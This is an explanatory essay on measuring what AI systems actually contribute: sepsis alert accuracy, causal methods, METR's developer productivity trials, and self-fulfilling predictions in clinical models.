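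Not all of the rise from 0.62 reflects an improvement in the model. The original version scored between 0.65 and 0.84 on the patients in the 2026 validation. Kamran and colleagues had studied only admitted patients, while the newer studies include emergency visits. Many emergency patients go home within hours and are easy to tell apart from people with sepsis. At Mass General Brigham, 68% of encounters were emergency visits without an admission, and the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients whom the emergency department admitted. The definition of sepsis also matters, since the Mass General Brigham scores gave AUROCs from 0.85 to 0.94 under three standard definitions. In the fairest comparison, which uses the same patients and the same definition, the new version beat the old one at all four health systems.

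Both 2026 studies mainly used a definition of sepsis that requires evidence of suspected infection, such as a culture and antibiotics. If doctors never recognised or treated a patient's sepsis, the patient therefore counts as not having had it, and an alert for that patient counts as a false alarm. An alert might help these patients most, but the studies cannot measure how many of them the model finds. The four-system validation also excluded 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count, and Epic advises against relying on scores that early.

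Most alerts were still false. At thresholds that caught 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. This can happen even when AUROC is high, because sepsis is rare. Suppose 33 of 1,000 patients have sepsis, and a model flags 62% of them and 12.4% of everyone else. It flags about 20 patients with sepsis and 120 without, so six in seven flagged patients don't have it.

### Counting patients and counting predictions

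Those proportions come from *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026), which tested version 2 on 31,951 hospitalisations at three hospitals in the Boston area. Clinicians did not see the scores, and the hospitals had not trained the model on their own patients. The AUROC was 0.86 when calculated per patient and 0.62 when calculated per prediction.

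In the per-patient analysis, each hospitalisation got a single score. For sepsis patients this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. In the per-prediction analysis, the researchers took the highest score from the previous two hours at each hour of a stay and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours. They averaged the results across hours, giving more weight to hours with more patients.

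If a patient's score sets off alerts for three days before sepsis begins, the per-patient analysis counts one success and ignores the earlier alerts. The per-prediction analysis counts most of them as false alarms, which is closer to what the nurse who had to answer them experienced. Length of stay also affected the result, because patients without sepsis stayed for a median of only 4.7 hours, which left the model little time to raise a false alarm about them. At Michigan, where patients without sepsis stayed for days, the same scoring method may have counted against the model.

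There were about six false alerts for every true one when counted per patient, and about 24 when counted per prediction. Many hospitals reduce the burden by muting alerts for a while after one fires. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUROC dropped to 0.53, probably because early false alarms muted later alerts that would have come at the right time.

The figure of 0.62 may not apply elsewhere. Counting per prediction, Wong and colleagues found AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.85 over a 12-hour horizon, and Dutta and colleagues found 0.84 over eight hours, both after local training. Per-prediction scoring also depends on the chosen horizon, since an alert nine hours before onset counts as false if the limit is eight. Per-patient scoring makes sense if a high score puts someone on a watch list once per stay, but hospitals that use the score for repeated alerts need to know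 how often false alerts will interrupt staff.

### Whether patients do better

These accuracy figures don't show whether the alerts help patients. The four-system validation was not designed to measure deaths, and a model that runs silently can't affect them. In an earlier before-and-after study by Cull and colleagues, the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44% after a hospital introduced alerts based on Epic's model. Dutta and colleagues warn that greater awareness of sepsis may have led staff to diagnose milder cases. If 20 of 100 sepsis patients die one year, and the next year staff also record 25 patients with mild cases who would have survived anyway, the death rate falls from 20% to 16% even though the same number of patients die.

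A rival system, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS), has a better reputation. Medical Xpress' *AI speeds sepsis detection to prevent hundreds of deaths* (2022) reported that patients were 20% less likely to die of sepsis because the system, developed at Johns Hopkins University, caught symptoms hours earlier. Mirugwe contrasts it with Epic's model and cites a "prospective multisite trial" that showed reduced mortality. The study was prospective and covered several sites, but the mortality comparison was not randomised.

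The systematic review *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that patients whose alerts a clinician confirmed within three hours had an 18.7% lower risk of dying in hospital, after statistical adjustment, than patients whose clinicians responded less promptly. Both groups had alerts, so the TREWS study estimated the effect of responding to them quickly. It could not show the effect of having TREWS because it had no comparison group without it.

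The figure is uncertain even as an estimate of the effect of a quick response, and the review rates the study at serious risk of bias. Clinicians may respond faster when a patient is obviously ill or clearly has an infection, or when the ward has enough staff. This could make the benefit of a quick response look smaller, because very ill patients are more likely to die, or larger, because patients on a well-staffed ward might do better with or without an alert. A doctor who already suspected sepsis would probably confirm the alert quickly, and might have treated the patient just as fast without it. In that case TREWS, like Epic's first model, would get credit for the doctor's suspicion.

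Testing whether alerts help requires a comparison group of similar patients whose alerts staff can't see. Yasir Tarabichi and colleagues created one in 2019 by randomly assigning patients in a Cleveland emergency department that used Epic's original model. ContagionLive's *Prospective Real-World Study Finds Epic Sepsis Model Speeds Antibiotics* reports that staff received alerts for 285 patients, while the system hid them for another 313. Patients in the alert group got antibiotics sooner, and Case Western Reserve University reports that they also spent more days alive and out of hospital.

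This was the same version that Kamran and colleagues found to be no better than chance before treatment. The trial took place in a different setting, the emergency department. Its alerts also went to a pharmacist, so it tested the software and the extra person together. The alerts may also have hurried doctors into giving antibiotics they were already considering. That would benefit patients even if the model had detected nothing the doctors didn't know.

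## Finding out what the AI itself contributed

Statisticians write the effect of an AI system on a person or task as

effect = Y(1) − Y(0)

where Y(1) is the outcome with the AI and Y(0) is the counterfactual outcome without it. Only one of the two ever happens. If a help-desk worker solves a customer's problem in six minutes with an AI assistant, Y(1) is six minutes. Asking the worker to solve the same problem again unaided wouldn't reveal Y(0), because the worker now knows the answer.

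Evaluators get around this by estimating the AI's average effect. In a randomised trial, such as the Cleveland trial of sepsis alerts, they assign the AI at random, so the two groups would have had similar outcomes on average without it. If the groups' outcomes then differ by more than chance can explain, the difference is an estimate of that effect.

However, we can learn little about individual cases from an average. If half the tasks in a trial take 10 minutes and half take 20, both with and without the AI, the AI may have changed nothing, or it may have halved the time for every slow task and doubled it for every fast one. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, explains that if people do each task only once, a trial can't measure the effect on any single task. It can only put limits on the share of tasks that the AI speeds up.

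### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

Most organisations launch an AI system without a trial and compare results before and after. Suppose a company gives one of its help desks an AI assistant, and the share of problems the desk resolves rises from 60% to 75%. The before-and-after comparison credits the assistant with 15 points. Over the same months, the rate at similar desks without the assistant rises from 60% to 71%, perhaps because the company fixed a common fault in its product. The assistant's contribution is then

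(75 − 60) − (71 − 60) = 15 − 11 = 4 points

and the other 11 points are a misattributed gain.

Economists call this method difference-in-differences. The desks don't have to start at the same level. If the comparison desks had gone from 50% to 61%, the answer would still be 4 percentage points. But the method assumes parallel trends, meaning that the first desk would have improved as much as the others without the assistant. This is an assumption about Y(0), so nobody can check it directly, although evaluators can check whether the desks changed by similar amounts before the launch.

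The assumption can be wrong in either direction. If the company gave the assistant to its most energetic manager, whose desk would have improved by 14 points anyway, the assistant contributed only 1 point. If it gave the assistant to a desk that was losing experienced staff and would have improved by only 5 points, the assistant contributed 10. The calculation also understates the effect if workers at the first desk share the assistant's solutions with the other desks, because the comparison group then benefits from the AI too.

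*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) applied a version of this method to 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Coding productivity rose, but the gain did not fully carry through to the amount of software the firms produced. Code review limited the gain from AI agents, which carry out programming tasks with little supervision. Reviews took longer, and reviewers sent back a larger share of the changes. A firm that measured only how fast its programmers wrote code would have had a sound estimate of the tools' effect on coding speed, but not of their effect on how much software it produced.

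When there is no comparison group, for example because every desk gets the assistant on the same day, evaluators can use an interrupted time series. They measure the outcome many times before the launch, extend the earlier trend, and compare it with the actual results. If the resolution rate had been rising by one point a month and stood at 60% at the launch, the trend would put it at 71% eleven months later. An actual rate of 75% would again suggest that the assistant contributed 4 points.

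Wilder and Zhou (2025), in *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact*, describe a hypothetical organisation whose results are better after the launch than before, but worse than its earlier progress predicted. Measured against that trend, the apparent gain is a loss.

An extended trend is only a forecast. A resolution rate can't rise by a point a month forever, and if it would have levelled off without the AI, the forecast is too high and the method underestimates the AI's benefit. The method also counts the effects of anything else that changed at the launch, such as new staff training or a quiet season, as effects of the AI. Wilder and Zhou want researchers to report at least the earlier trend and any change in the people the system serves, so readers can judge how much these factors matter.

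### People, AI and both together

Comparing people who have an AI with people who don't shows whether the AI helps them, but finding out whether the people help the AI takes a third condition in which the AI works alone. *From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026) gives an example in which people made the right decision 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. The AI raised people's accuracy by 14 percentage points, but the two together were still 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. Someone who had tested only the AI would have overestimated how accurate people would be when using it.

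The largest recent review of such experiments found the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, had AI agents search the literature on people working with generative AI and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. On average, people with AI scored 0.53 standard deviations higher than people alone (confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). If scores follow a normal distribution, the average person with AI did better than about 70% of people without it. But in the 171 results that also included the AI alone, people with AI scored 0.35 standard deviations below whichever did better alone, the person or the AI (confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

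The same researchers published an earlier review in 2024, covering 106 experiments that mostly used older kinds of AI, with corresponding figures of 0.64 and −0.23. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the shortfall in that review came from decision tasks, while combinations did better than either partner at creating content. It also notes that the overall shortfall disappeared in the studies from 2022 and 2023. This gave some reason to think the problem was fading, but the new review found a shortfall again in an almost entirely different set of experiments with newer systems.

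The size of the shortfall is less certain than its interval suggests. The researchers had to use measured scores to decide whether the person or the AI did better alone, and the higher of two noisy scores tends to overstate true performance. This makes the combination look somewhat worse than it is, especially where people and AI are about equally good. Results also varied widely between experiments, and the few that tested the AI alone may not be typical. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage of the automated process.

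The right comparison depends on the decision. A hospital that will always have a doctor make the diagnosis needs to compare doctors with and without the AI. The AI's score alone is useful to an organisation that might let the AI do the task unaided, but it can mislead everyone else. When OpenAI announced GDPval, its collection of professional tasks, it said that leading models could complete them roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo contrasts this with the GDPval paper, which also counts the time an expert spends reviewing the output and redoing whatever fails. With that time included, GPT-5 made the work between 1.12 and 1.39 times as fast. Lijo calculates that even if every draft had been perfect, the review would have limited the speed-up to 3.6 times.

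### Sixteen developers and 246 tasks

METR's 2025 trial is the best-known attempt to measure what AI contributes to real programming work. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial, which recruited 16 developers and paid them $150 an hour. They worked on open-source projects they had contributed to for an average of five years, and the projects averaged over a million lines of code. The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs and adding features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI.

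The researchers then decided at random whether developers could use AI on each task. They allowed any AI tools on 136 tasks and no generative AI on the other 110. When developers used AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. The developers reported how long they spent on each task, including time spent on any changes the project's reviewers requested.

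Earlier field studies counted lines of code or completed tasks. AI can raise those numbers without anyone getting more done, because it may write longer code or lead people to divide their work into smaller pieces. Becker and colleagues avoided this by having developers define the tasks before random assignment.

Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39% longer. The developers had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a 39% reduction, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%.

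The developers' estimate of AI's effect was therefore wrong by about 40 percentage points, although their forecasts of how long tasks would take matched the actual times fairly well, with a correlation of about 0.6 both with AI and without it. A developer who finishes a task with AI knows how long it took but has to imagine how long it would have taken otherwise. Screen recordings showed that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking for information, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for answers and reviewing them. Some said that working with AI took less effort, and they may have mistaken this for working faster.

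Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it didn't help. They knew their projects very well, the projects were large and complex, and the AI lacked unwritten knowledge about them. The AI was also unreliable, and developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. The evidence counted against six other reasons, including cheating, which the researchers found in only 3 of 54 recordings. The evidence was unclear for the remaining nine.

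The size of the slowdown depends on the calculation. In the raw data, tasks took 34% longer with AI, but the AI group happened to get slightly harder tasks. Adjusting for the developers' forecasts brings the figure down to 19%, which measures the typical proportional change per task. Lijo reanalysed the data and found a 24% slowdown in total working time, a measure that gives long tasks more weight.

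Lijo also calculated that AI could have sped up anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks. The trial therefore doesn't show that AI slowed developers down on most tasks, because large delays on a minority of them could have produced the same average.

### When developers won't work without AI

The 2025 result applies to tools that are now well out of date, and to people who had less to gain from help than newcomers would. METR began a second trial with newer tools in August 2025, covering more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*.

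| Trial and group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| First trial, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both estimates from the second trial suggest that AI saved time, although neither rules out a slowdown. METR considers them unreliable because some developers avoided tasks they might have to do without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks for this reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without. Other developers refused to join the study. METR had also cut the pay to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to work without AI.

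An invented example shows how this hides a benefit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 50% of the time on three and 5% on each of the other seven. The average saving is (3 × 50 + 7 × 5) / 10 = 18.5%. If the developer submits only those seven, the researchers will measure a saving of 5%, however carefully they randomise.

Some developers also failed to complete tasks after learning that they couldn't use AI, and one completed none of them. This is a different problem because it makes the two groups of tasks less comparable. If developers abandon the hardest tasks in the group without AI, the remaining tasks take less time on average, and AI again appears less useful than it is.

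METR concludes that its figures probably understate how much time AI saved. That seems right, but it depends on whether developers could tell which tasks AI would help with most. In the first trial, they misjudged the average effect, though they may still have known which tasks would benefit more than others. The time records were also unreliable for people who ran several agents at once or worked on something else while an agent was busy. These errors could go either way, so the size of the bias is less clear than its likely direction.

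In the sepsis studies, software got credit for what doctors already suspected. This trial probably underestimated the AI's contribution, because it did not include the tasks where the AI helped most. More scepticism about every reported gain would correct the overestimate in the sepsis studies but make the underestimate here worse.

### Surveys and later measurements

Surveys avoid this problem because respondents don't have to give up AI. In a survey that METR published in May 2026, 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and academics, estimated how much AI had changed the value and speed of their work. The median estimate was 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how the question was worded, and 3 times the speed.

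Gains in speed and value can differ because people take on new tasks when AI makes them faster. In *Task Substitution and Uplift*, another publication from May 2026, METR distinguishes the speedup on tasks people would have done anyway, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. Suppose a researcher used to spend a 40-hour week on analysis. She now spends 36 hours on analysis, at the same pace as before, and 4 hours using AI to build a dashboard that would have taken her 44 hours by hand. Her week's work would have taken 80 hours without AI, so she could truthfully report that she is twice as fast. If the dashboard is worth as much to her project as 5 hours of analysis, her week's work is worth 41 hours of analysis, a 2.5% gain in value.

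Respondents may also overestimate the gain in value. METR looked closely at seven people who had reported gains of at least tenfold on two or more questions. It could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had exaggerated. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the 2025 trial, though that knowledge could also have made them too cautious. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and those who did may have been unusually enthusiastic about AI.

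Subtracting the 2025 trial's 40-point error from these answers to correct them would be a mistake. That error was about time, while the main survey questions were about value, and the people and tools were different. METR knows of no other study that has compared survey answers with experimental results for the same people and the same measure, so there is little basis for a general correction.

METR has looked for methods that don't require people to work without AI. In February 2026, it analysed 5,305 transcripts of its staff using Claude Code, a programming agent, to see whether it could use them to put an upper limit on the productivity gain. People choose which tasks to give an agent, so the time savings on those tasks are likely to exceed the savings across all their work.

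METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot in which every participant had eight hours to make the same AI training program run faster. Participants were randomly given either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, so the newer model made them about 1.8 times as fast. Participants couldn't hold back tasks, and nobody had to work without AI. But without a no-AI group, the pilot can only show how much better one model was than the other on this task, so it can't show how much either model contributed.

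A comparison group is even harder to find when the subject is an entire company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined whether AI was speeding up research at the company that makes Claude. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI.

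METR couldn't observe Anthropic working without AI, so it compared the company with its own past and considered other explanations. It was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the speedup. But the estimated pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and it was 1.4 times when METR included other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure closely, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The doubling was also measured on benchmarks, so it doesn't establish how much faster research became on harder, less well-defined problems.

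### What randomisation leaves open

A randomised trial can show that the AI caused a change in whatever the researchers measured. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) lists ways this can go wrong, such as people in the comparison group secretly using AI or a developer updating the model halfway through. But a trial without these faults can still measure the wrong thing. Wilder and Zhou give the example of health projects that record whether people engage with messages because it is harder to find out whether their health improves.

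Time is a similar proxy for productivity, because people can save time by checking less. Lijo imagines two analysts who use AI to write a short brief that takes 90 minutes by hand. One corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other doesn't check and finishes in 6. In a trial that recorded only time, the second analyst would look more productive, although someone else would eventually have to deal with the errors. In a real experiment, management consultants with AI were faster than those without it but 19 percentage points less likely to get the right answer, on a task the researchers had chosen because AI handled it badly.

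Lijo suggests measuring errors in the finished work as well as time, then calculating how long an error would have to take to fix before the tool stops being worthwhile. If AI saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per hundred tasks, the break-even point is 18 / 0.03 = 600 minutes per error, so the tool is worth using if a typical error takes less than ten hours to fix. METR's first trial partly accounted for errors, because the time it recorded included revisions after review. In the second trial, some developers said that their code quality or amount of testing differed depending on whether they had used AI.

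A trial also measures an effect only over the period it covers, and the effect may change as people gain experience. In an industry study, *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026), an AI agent didn't help developers finish more tasks or work faster on either of two separate days. But the gap in code quality between work with and without the agent narrowed between the days, and the researchers expect productivity to change with training. METR's first trial found no clear improvement as developers gained their first 30 to 50 hours of experience with Cursor.

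METR's design also could not have shown whether using AI made the developers better or worse at programming. Each developer did some tasks with AI and some without. If months of using AI had weakened a developer's skills, the tasks without AI would have taken longer too, which could have made AI look more helpful. To detect a change in skill, researchers would have to assign some people to use AI and others to work without it, then later test everyone without AI.

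## When a deployed system changes the outcomes used to grade it

Hospitals usually check a risk model by comparing its predictions with what later happened to patients. Once doctors act on the predictions, this comparison can mislead even if every record is correct, because the model has influenced the outcomes.

Suppose a model flags 100 patients and gives each a 40% risk of a serious complication. Doctors treat them all, the treatment halves the risk, and 20 have the complication. The model correctly predicted Y(0), the outcome without the alert, but the hospital could only record Y(1), the outcome with it. The alerts prevented 20 complications, yet an evaluator who compares 40% with 20% will conclude that the model badly overestimates risk. The prediction was self-defeating because acting on it stopped it from coming true.

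The hospital can't correct this mistake using its own figures. If the true risk had been 20% and the treatment had done nothing, 20 patients would also have fallen ill. The records can therefore be identical whether the model is useful or exaggerates risk.

A model that predicts illness appears less accurate as doctors prevent more of that illness. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this with a published hospital model. The simulation relabelled some flagged but untreated patients as treated, and counted some of those treatments as successful. The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients by risk, fell as treatment became more frequent and more effective, even though the predictions stayed the same. A hospital that relied on the lower AUROC alone might switch off a model that was helping doctors prevent illness.

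### A harmful model that looks accurate

Predictions can also be self-fulfilling, which can hide harm. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give less palliative radiotherapy because of its side effects. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then reserves radiotherapy for the patients with the best predicted survival, who have slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the centre has withdrawn it from the patients it helps.

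Suppose there are 100 patients with slow-growing tumours and 100 with fast-growing ones. When the centre treated everyone, 70 of the slow group and 30 of the fast group survived for six months. Under the new rule, 70 of the slow group still survive, but only 10 of the fast group do. The model's AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.81, even though 20 more patients die within six months.

Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, some models can harm patients while their AUROC holds steady or rises. In this setting, a single yes-or-no feature, such as fast or slow growth, divides the patients into two groups. Doctors used to treat everyone or no one, and now they treat only one group. The mix of patients stays the same. High accuracy on historical data doesn't rule out this harm.

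The result follows because the AUROC depends on how far apart the two groups' outcomes are. In the example, only the fast group's treatment changes, so the gap can widen only if that group does worse. The meaning of a change in AUROC therefore depends on who got the treatment before and who gets it now.

| Who gets treatment now | Who got it before | If the AUROC rises | If the AUROC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
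| Patients likely to do well | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Patients likely to do well | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Patients likely to do badly | No one | Harm | Benefit |

The researchers don't recommend using these rules to approve new models, and real treatment policies are rarely so simple. Their evidence consists of proofs and simulations, which show that a harmful model can still have good accuracy figures, but not how often this happens. In some of the simulations, a harmful model's AUROC rose by more than 0.1 without any extreme treatment effects.

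They also suggest that successful treatment might help explain low scores such as the one in the 2021 validation of the Epic Sepsis Model. This explanation doesn't fit that validation, because staff had received no alerts about the patients in it.

A model is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the patients it gives a 30% chance of survival actually survive. The cancer model would fail a calibration check because it predicted 30% survival for the fast group and only 10% survived. The obvious correction is to lower the prediction to 10%, but that would make withholding radiotherapy look even more sensible.

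Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after deployment, it has not changed the predicted outcome in either group. Either the treatment stayed the same or changing it did not affect that outcome. They conclude that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This is slightly too strong, because a model that led doctors to drop an ineffective treatment would leave survival unchanged but spare patients the side effects.

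### Performative prediction

Predictions that influence their own outcomes are called performative. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, developed a general theory of them for machine learning. One of their examples is a bank that charges higher interest to applicants it expects to default, which makes them more likely to default. They judge a model by its error on the data that its own use produces:

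performative risk of model θ = average error of θ on D(θ)

where D(θ) is the distribution of cases and outcomes that results when people act on θ. A model is performatively optimal if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is performatively stable if no other model would have a lower error on the data it has produced, so retraining on those data gives the same model again.

A version of their arithmetic shows the difference. Suppose 70% of a bank's riskier borrowers would default on ordinary terms. The bank charges more when it predicts more defaults, and every 10 points its prediction rises above 50% add 2 points to the default rate. If the bank predicts 70%, 74% default. If it retrains the model to predict 74%, 74.8% default. Repeated retraining settles at 75%, where predictions match outcomes exactly. The model is then stable and perfectly calibrated, but the bank's higher charges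 cause 5 points of the default rate.

The optimal model is worse for these borrowers. It predicts a default rate of about 83%, but about 77% default. Its average squared error is still slightly lower than the stable model's (0.183 versus 0.188) because the borrowers' behaviour has become more predictable. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a later overview with the same main title, calls this steering, as opposed to learning.

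Stability and optimality in this sense both concern prediction error, so neither means that people are better off. Stability doesn't guarantee accuracy either. Perdomo and colleagues prove that, for suitable measures of error, retraining settles on a stable model close to the optimal one if small changes to the model have only small effects on the data. But *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) shows that even where retraining settles, the only stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. *Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) finds that when predictions have a strong influence, several outcomes can be equally accurate but differ in how well off people are. A bank that wants fewer defaults therefore has to measure defaults as well as prediction error.

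### Retraining on affected outcomes

Developers often respond to falling accuracy by retraining a model on recent records. If doctors acted on the old model's predictions, the new model's predictions will reflect the effects of their actions. In the opening example, retraining would produce a model that gives similar patients a 20% risk. If doctors treat only patients above 30%, they will stop treating this group, and 40 of the next 100 will fall ill. The next retraining will restore the 40% prediction, and the cycle will repeat.

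In *Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias*, Liley, Emerson and colleagues (2020) prove that scores can alternate like this even without a sharp threshold, if doctors respond strongly enough to changes in the score. They compare the problem to flu vaccination. Widespread vaccination lowers the risk of flu, and someone who looked only at the new figures might decide that vaccination was no longer needed.

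If doctors respond less sharply to the scores, the scores settle, though not always at a level that is good for the patient. Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues (2022), in *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating*, describe a patient whose risk is 50% without treatment and 10% with it. If doctors match the strength of treatment to the predicted risk, the score may settle at 30%. The prediction is then correct, so further retraining doesn't change it, but the patient gets milder treatment than an untreated risk of 50% would justify.

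Retraining can also entrench a self-fulfilling prediction. Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models*, illustrate this with ECMO, in which a machine oxygenates the blood outside the body. In their example, a model estimates that a patient with severe lung failure and a past stem-cell transplant has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital offers ECMO only to patients with at least a 10% chance, so this patient and others like them go without it and die. The retrained model puts the chance of survival at 0%. If ECMO improves, the hospital's records won't show that it could now save such patients, because none of them receive it.

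### Records the model has not affected

Data from before deployment are free of the model's influence. Hospitals can collect more by running a model silently, with its predictions hidden from clinicians. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a six-month silent test at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London, in which the software stored predictions for 1,052 admissions. The results of such a test go out of date as patients and treatments change, and the hospital can't collect more data of this kind once doctors see predictions for every patient.

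Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn against evaluating a model only on patients whom it scored but doctors didn't treat. Doctors often have good reasons for leaving someone untreated, so these patients may differ from others with the same score.

Ansari and colleagues instead try to reconstruct what would have happened without the model. If other evidence shows that the treatment in the opening example lowers risk by 20 percentage points, an evaluator can add those points to the observed 20% and recover the original 40%. In simulations, their full method gave estimates close to the model's true accuracy. But the method requires a sound estimate of the treatment's effect. An estimate from ordinary records is reliable only if researchers have accounted for everything that influences both who gets treated and who falls ill, and they can't verify that they have.

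A hospital can avoid that assumption by withholding the model's output for a random group of patients, called a holdout set. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues use the example of a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. Clinicians would treat women in the holdout set according to best practice, without calculating a score. Developers would then retrain the score on those women's outcomes. Comparing the two groups would also show whether using the score improved care, as in any randomised trial.

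A larger holdout set produces a better score but leaves more people without one. If N is the total number of patients and n the number in the holdout set, then

total cost = n × (cost per patient without a score) + (N − n) × (cost per patient with a score trained on n people)

Costs here can include illness as well as money. With a suitable holdout size and updating schedule, the excess cost compared with using a perfect score grows no faster than N to the power of two thirds, where N is the number of patients. At that rate, eight times as many patients would mean about four times the excess cost. If developers never update the score, or if they retrain it on outcomes that its use has affected, the excess cost grows at least in proportion to N. The proof assumes that more accurate scores lead to better care, which was not true at the imaginary cancer centre.

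### Whether withholding an alert is ethical

Patients in a holdout set go without information that might help them, and they usually haven't agreed to this. Asking for volunteers would respect patients' choices, but volunteers are rarely typical, so a model retrained on them could be less accurate for everyone else.

Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024), in *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, argue that whether it is ethical to withhold risk scores from a holdout set of patients depends on the model. They are fairly open to holdout sets for SPARRA, a Scottish score that estimates a person's risk of emergency admission over the next year, because family doctors treat it as one consideration among many and any harm from withholding it would probably be small and slow. For the Epic Sepsis Model, they call a holdout set "a gross violation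 of widely accepted clinical research ethics", because a missed case could quickly become deadly and the patients are too ill to give proper consent.

Their argument assumes that an accurate model improves care, but alerts don't always do so. *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults* reports that seven of ten non-randomised studies of alerts for acute kidney injury found better patient outcomes. Randomised trials found less benefit, and one from 2021 found higher death rates with alerts in non-teaching hospitals. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies covering 41,837 patients and found no reduction in deaths, although kidney injuries were less likely to get worse. Patients who don't get an untested alert may be no worse off, so withholding it at random is as justified as in any trial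 of an unproven treatment.

The Cleveland trial of sepsis alerts shows that withholding alerts can leave patients worse off. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* reports that patients whose alerts reached staff spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 for patients whose alerts the system withheld.

Once a trial has shown that a sepsis alert helps patients, continuing to hide it would be much harder to defend than the trial itself, because the aim would then be to keep the model accurate for future patients. Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that, without a holdout set, everyone eventually gets a less accurate score. That is a good reason to use a holdout set for a score like SPARRA, but a weak reason to keep hiding the sepsis alert.

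### Bounds without a new trial

Even a hospital willing to run trials can't run one for every model update. Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026), in *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, use existing data to calculate the best and worst average outcomes an untested model could produce. Their central assumption, counterfactual correctness, is that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome for a person than an incorrect one would have.

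The method can work with only records from before any AI was in use. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 and averaged 0.7 for every kind of patient. Among 100 patients, the new model would have raised no alert for 80, a correct alert for 15 and a false alert for 5. The method assumes that nothing changes for the 80, so their average stays at 0.7. It also assumes that the 15 do no worse than before, so their average is between 0.7 and 1, and that the 5 do no better, so theirs is between 0 and 0.7. The average for all 100 must therefore be between 0.665 and 0.745.

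The more alerts a model raises, the wider the bounds become. Zhang and colleagues showed this with simulated bail decisions, based on data from a real experiment in which judges saw risk scores from 1 to 6. Their outcome measure rewarded decisions when defendants appeared in court and slightly penalized requiring bail.

| Alert threshold | Bounds | Width | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious: scores above 3 | 0.624 to 0.764 | 0.140 | 0.696 |
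| Aggressive: scores above 1 | 0.349 to 0.803 | 0.454 | 0.695 |

The two thresholds produced almost the same average outcome, so the wider bounds reflect greater uncertainty rather than worse results. An earlier method that didn't use counterfactual correctness gave bounds with widths of 0.281 and 0.802.

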